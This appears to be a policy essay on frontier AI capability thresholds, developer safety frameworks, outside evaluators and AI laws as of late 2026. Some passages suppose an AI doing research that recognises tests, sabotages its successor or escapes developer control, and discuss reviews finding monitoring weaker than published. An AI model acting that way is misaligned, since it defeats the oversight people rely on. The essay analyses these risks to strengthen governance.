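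A defender of thresholds can reply that a company can act before it knows whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards would carry a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If safeguards would prevent the attack and cost $20 million a year, they are worth having once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 2% ($20 million / $1 billion). If the only effective response is a long delay that costs $600 million, the chance has to exceed 60%.

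These figures are invented, but they show why the same tests can be good enough for one purpose and not another. For a model that outscores most virologists, putting the chance below 2% would be hard to justify, and 60% would be almost as hard to defend using only its test scores.

Google's framework treats tests with a safety buffer as good enough to act on. That works until a test saturates, after which every new model sets off the alert and the company learns only that it should remain cautious.

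### Having safeguards ready

Anthropic's experience supports this premise for the first level of weapons safeguards. The company says it put its ASL-3 protections in place on its own and at reasonable cost. It also says it built more accurate classifiers because its policy made staff treat them as a requirement for launch.

Higher security levels are much harder to reach. RAND's top level is meant to stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that this is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A company could predict years in advance that its models would reach a threshold requiring this level and still not be ready.

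A developer without the right safeguards should wait until it has them. The third premise can therefore be false without causing disaster, but only if the developer is really willing to wait.

### Acting on the result

Williams and Freund describe a perverse incentive in Anthropic's old policy: the more a threshold crossing would cost the company, the more reason it had not to declare one. Since each developer judges its own models, it can often avoid declaring a crossing by interpreting ambiguous evidence in its own favor.

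A public promise does make this harder. A company that openly released a model without the safeguards it had promised would face criticism and perhaps intervention by regulators. OpenAI also rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, which shows that a company can reach a conclusion about its own model that costs it money.

But a company can also change its promise before its models reach the threshold. Anthropic did this in February 2026 and gave the most detailed explanation from any developer of what went wrong with thresholds.

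### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risks acceptable. This implied that it would pause if its safeguards were not good enough. Anthropic removed that language in the February version.

Anthropic gave three reasons: capability levels had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate had moved against regulation, and a company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements at the higher levels.

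Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed an important capability threshold, the company could add its own safeguards and use the evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. In practice, it could report only that it was unable to rule out a crossing. That was enough to justify its own precautions, but it was a weak argument for asking competitors to take the same precautions.

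Anthropic also argued that the world could become less safe if a careful developer paused while others continued. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

The company could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily. It rejected that option because doing so would have undermined the policy's intent.

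### What replaced it

The new policy has two main documents. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot meet it. The Risk Report, produced every three to six months, estimates the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explains whether their benefits justify that risk.

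Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that is clearly better than its own and no more expensive to adopt, but it did not promise to delay a model while it catches up.

Anthropic now recommends that any developer past a threshold make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. It no longer gives a fixed list of controls for future levels. This shift began in October 2024, when the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and started requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand.

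With an argument, a developer can use evidence that a pass mark leaves out, such as mistakes the model makes in real work or how well the safeguards hold up. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good argument. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. Outsiders can at least see whether a model passed a fixed test, even if the test was badly chosen.

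### How GovAI's researchers judged the rewrite

Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but became more positive after studying it, partly because the old commitment was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version widened this exception to cover any case in which a developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

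In February, Anthropic mainly changed its default plan for future safeguards. It had planned strong ones, which it could weaken if rivals did not match them. It now plans weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It kept all its existing safeguards.

Williams and Freund still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the Risk Reports. But they prefer an honest account of the company's limits to a promise it would not keep. If Anthropic had retained the promise and then used its exception, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

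Williams and Freund also identify commitments Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for any model above a certain level of capability. This is a good criticism, because the problem of acting alone explains why Anthropic cannot promise a long pause, but not why it left out commitments that would have burdened it little. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

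### Alternatives to relying on tests

When tests are ambiguous, Anthropic makes an overall case for safety. Google also requires a safety case at its critical levels, and OpenAI is working towards safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the science is ready for safety cases about the risk of humans losing control of AI. Companies do not make structured safety claims that others could clearly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

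Her objection applies much more to automated research than to weapons. Testers can check whether a classifier blocks 99% of dangerous requests, but it is much harder to check that an AI doing research would never sabotage its successor, especially if the AI recognises tests.

Others, including Panjabi (2026) in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, want clearer triggers. He gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia. His team had to advise whether to brief the president at once, and had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. Data from nearby emergency rooms showed no unexpected rise in cases, so he advised waiting. The agreement helped the team avoid both dismissing a real emergency and escalating a false one.

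Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI and biology, and proposes three triggers, each with its own response:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert | Independent evaluators red-team models before deployment |
| Someone orders a worrying AI-generated sequence from a DNA supplier or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarking and tracing for biological design tools |
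| AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories |

These triggers are closer to real danger than test scores are, but they may come too late, because someone who orders such a sequence may already be trying to cause harm. The responses would also work best if they were in place beforehand. For example, nobody can trace an AI-generated sequence until the tracing tools exist. Panjabi's list may therefore be more useful as a list of things to build now than as a set of conditions to wait for.

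A trigger also binds a company only if the company cannot change it. Mowshowitz expects developers to redefine or ignore an inconvenient threshold, and the rewrites at Anthropic and OpenAI give that prediction some support. Fixed tests and consequences would help, but only if someone outside the company controlled them.

Another approach is to apply safeguards to every frontier model without first deciding which ones are dangerous. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes close to this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says the bill would require developers to get approval before releasing any advanced model. For known weapons, developers already treat each new top model as over the threshold. Default safeguards remove the incentive to classify a borderline model as safe. But they impose the same burden whether or not a model is dangerous, and someone must still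 decide which models count as advanced.

Some people think companies overstate the weapons risk. Epoch AI's doubts about written tests lend some support to this view, as does the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better at the main task. Panjabi agrees that AI has not removed the need for DNA, equipment and a working laboratory, but he thinks these physical barriers are where governments can still reduce the risk.

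The sceptics have a good case that a high test score does not prove a novice could make a weapon. Their case against precautions is weaker, because the largest laboratory trial used models from 2025 and could easily have missed a doubling in success. Even if they are right about weapons, their argument has little bearing on automated research, which does not depend on a novice's laboratory skills.

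### Comparing a model with its rivals

Anthropic's main argument against pausing while its rivals continue is about marginal risk. OpenAI and Google also allow themselves to consider rivals' safeguards when setting their own.

Anthropic's February policy requires more procedure. If the company thinks the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must approve the Risk Report.

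Marginal risk is relevant to weapons assistance. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, and together these models create a 1% chance of an attack each year. If one company withdraws its model, attackers can use another, so the chance stays at about 1%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost nothing to the risk. Yet the three together are responsible for the whole 1%, which would disappear if they all improved their safeguards.

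A marginal analysis can show that one company's restraint would achieve little, but not that the total risk is acceptable. Anthropic accepts this distinction and says it will acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

The argument is much weaker for accidents with automated research. If one company's automated researchers have a 1% chance of escaping its control, and a second company independently runs the same risk, the chance of at least one escape rises to almost 2% (1 − 0.99²), so the second company cannot excuse the risk it adds by pointing to the first. It might still argue that it would use automated research more safely than a rival that would otherwise take the lead. But that is a prediction about the race between them, and each company is likely to think it is the safer one.

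Comparisons also require information that companies may not have. Anthropic says it will often be unable to tell whether the conditions for its competitor-related commitments apply. OpenAI proposes shared rules to address this. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* explains that, when deciding whether to continue, each developer would then have a clearer idea of what its rivals had to do. OpenAI wants the first shared check to cover how well people can monitor a model.

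### What outside reviewers can add

If developers judge their own arguments, outsiders need a way to check those arguments. Under Anthropic's February policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a nearly complete version of the Risk Report and may publish their disagreements with it.

But the policy requires a full review only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed enough from the public version that readers cannot judge the risk for themselves. The company must first conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, so if it wrongly concludes that the model has not, the rule does not require anyone to check. Anthropic listed further changes to its review and redaction rules in August.

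Anthropic has sought reviews that its policy did not require. In October, METR published one of these, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the risk that Anthropic's models would cause a catastrophe through their own misbehaviour. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to safeguards and to training meant to make the models behave well.

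Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This matters more for the future than their agreement about the July models. As models improve, weak capabilities will no longer be a reason for reassurance, and Anthropic would then depend on these methods.

The review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it did neither. Even so, examples missing from the public version of the report made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

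METR had better terms for its November review of automated research. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the removed material.

### Working inside the company

Several groups want evaluators to work inside the companies. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, recommends giving them much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. They would work continuously, publish detailed reports at least once a quarter, and have a clear way to escalate serious concerns. GovAI suggests starting with how companies monitor their AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models are aligned.

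Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Evaluators can have access without being independent. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. It also asks that AI companies not own or govern evaluators, or have other significant business with them. The signatories want several evaluation organisations at each company, free to explain where they disagree.

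OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study models during training, testing and internal use, and they may publicly explain the limits on their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-like access Sam Altman promised in September.

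Embedded evaluators should help most with the automated-research thresholds, because most of the evidence is inside the company. They could also help with weapons safeguards. For example, they might have noticed that Anthropic's biological classifiers were not running on its feedback platforms, which no test of the finished model would have shown. They can do little to settle whether a novice could use a model to make a weapon.

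Government institutes do not depend on developers for business, but they often depend on them for access to models. The Next Web reported in 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let a US Commerce Department office evaluate their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024. The office had fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach to AI, including the lack of legal powers to access models and to stop dangerous ones.

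*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the US companies SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have also made voluntary promises to the White House. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor can check whether a company follows its standards, but it will be harder to tell whether those standards would detect a dangerous model. Cotra worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science in this way.

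### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York specify by law which developers are covered and what kinds of harm matter, but they leave developers to decide what a model must be able to do before it needs weapons or research safeguards.

The EU goes furthest. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the act. The code covers CBRN weapons, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation. For each of these, signatories must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must also state what level of risk they will accept and proceed only if the model's risk stays within that level.

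This lets regulators enforce the if-then structure, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to fine developers or restrict their models. But each developer still writes its own tiers, so two companies could set them at different levels and both comply.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million.

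SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable while they are in effect, but the company can still change them. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. An earlier version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators removed the ban and brought the act much closer to California's law, so it also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves.

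Companies have responded by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. The promises regulators can enforce may therefore be narrower than the ones that attract public attention.

The closest thing to an official capability threshold is in a US executive order from June 2026, but it covers hacking, not weapons or AI research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies set a classified threshold. If a model meets it, the government asks participating developers for access for up to 30 days before they release the model to selected partners. The order moves the decision from companies to the government but makes it no easier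 to check. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error.

### Proposals for government thresholds

Three bills in the US Congress would give the government more power. This table compares them with the existing rules, as of early December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Who sets the capability threshold | Can the government block a model? | Status |
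|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developer | Yes | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | No | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developer | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| US executive order | Government, for hacking only | No, access is voluntary | In force |
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Yes | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Government, through licensing | Yes | Bill |
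| FRONTIER Act | No binding federal standard | Yes | Revised bill |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. The government could also limit how fast a developer's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

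Most of the SAFE AI Act would not apply for 18 months, though the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will double five times in those 18 months, a 32-fold increase. A threshold written into the law today could be badly out of date by then, so legislators have good reason to let an expert body set and update it.

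California might move faster. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI companies.

The companies want some government role. In June, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately decide the rules and safeguards. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The bill would set a level of harm in law, but someone would still have to decide whether a particular model could cause that much harm, which is the hardest step.

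A US proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), addresses that step. Federal agencies and national laboratories would create a common scale of AI hazard levels, each with required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

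The proposal compares this scale to the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. The nuclear comparison is too optimistic, because a nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Biosafety levels are a better comparison, because experts have to judge how dangerous an organism is and how people will work with it. Government experts who judged AI models would face the same ambiguous tests as the companies do now. But they could apply one definition to every developer, and no developer could rewrite it as its own model approached the threshold.
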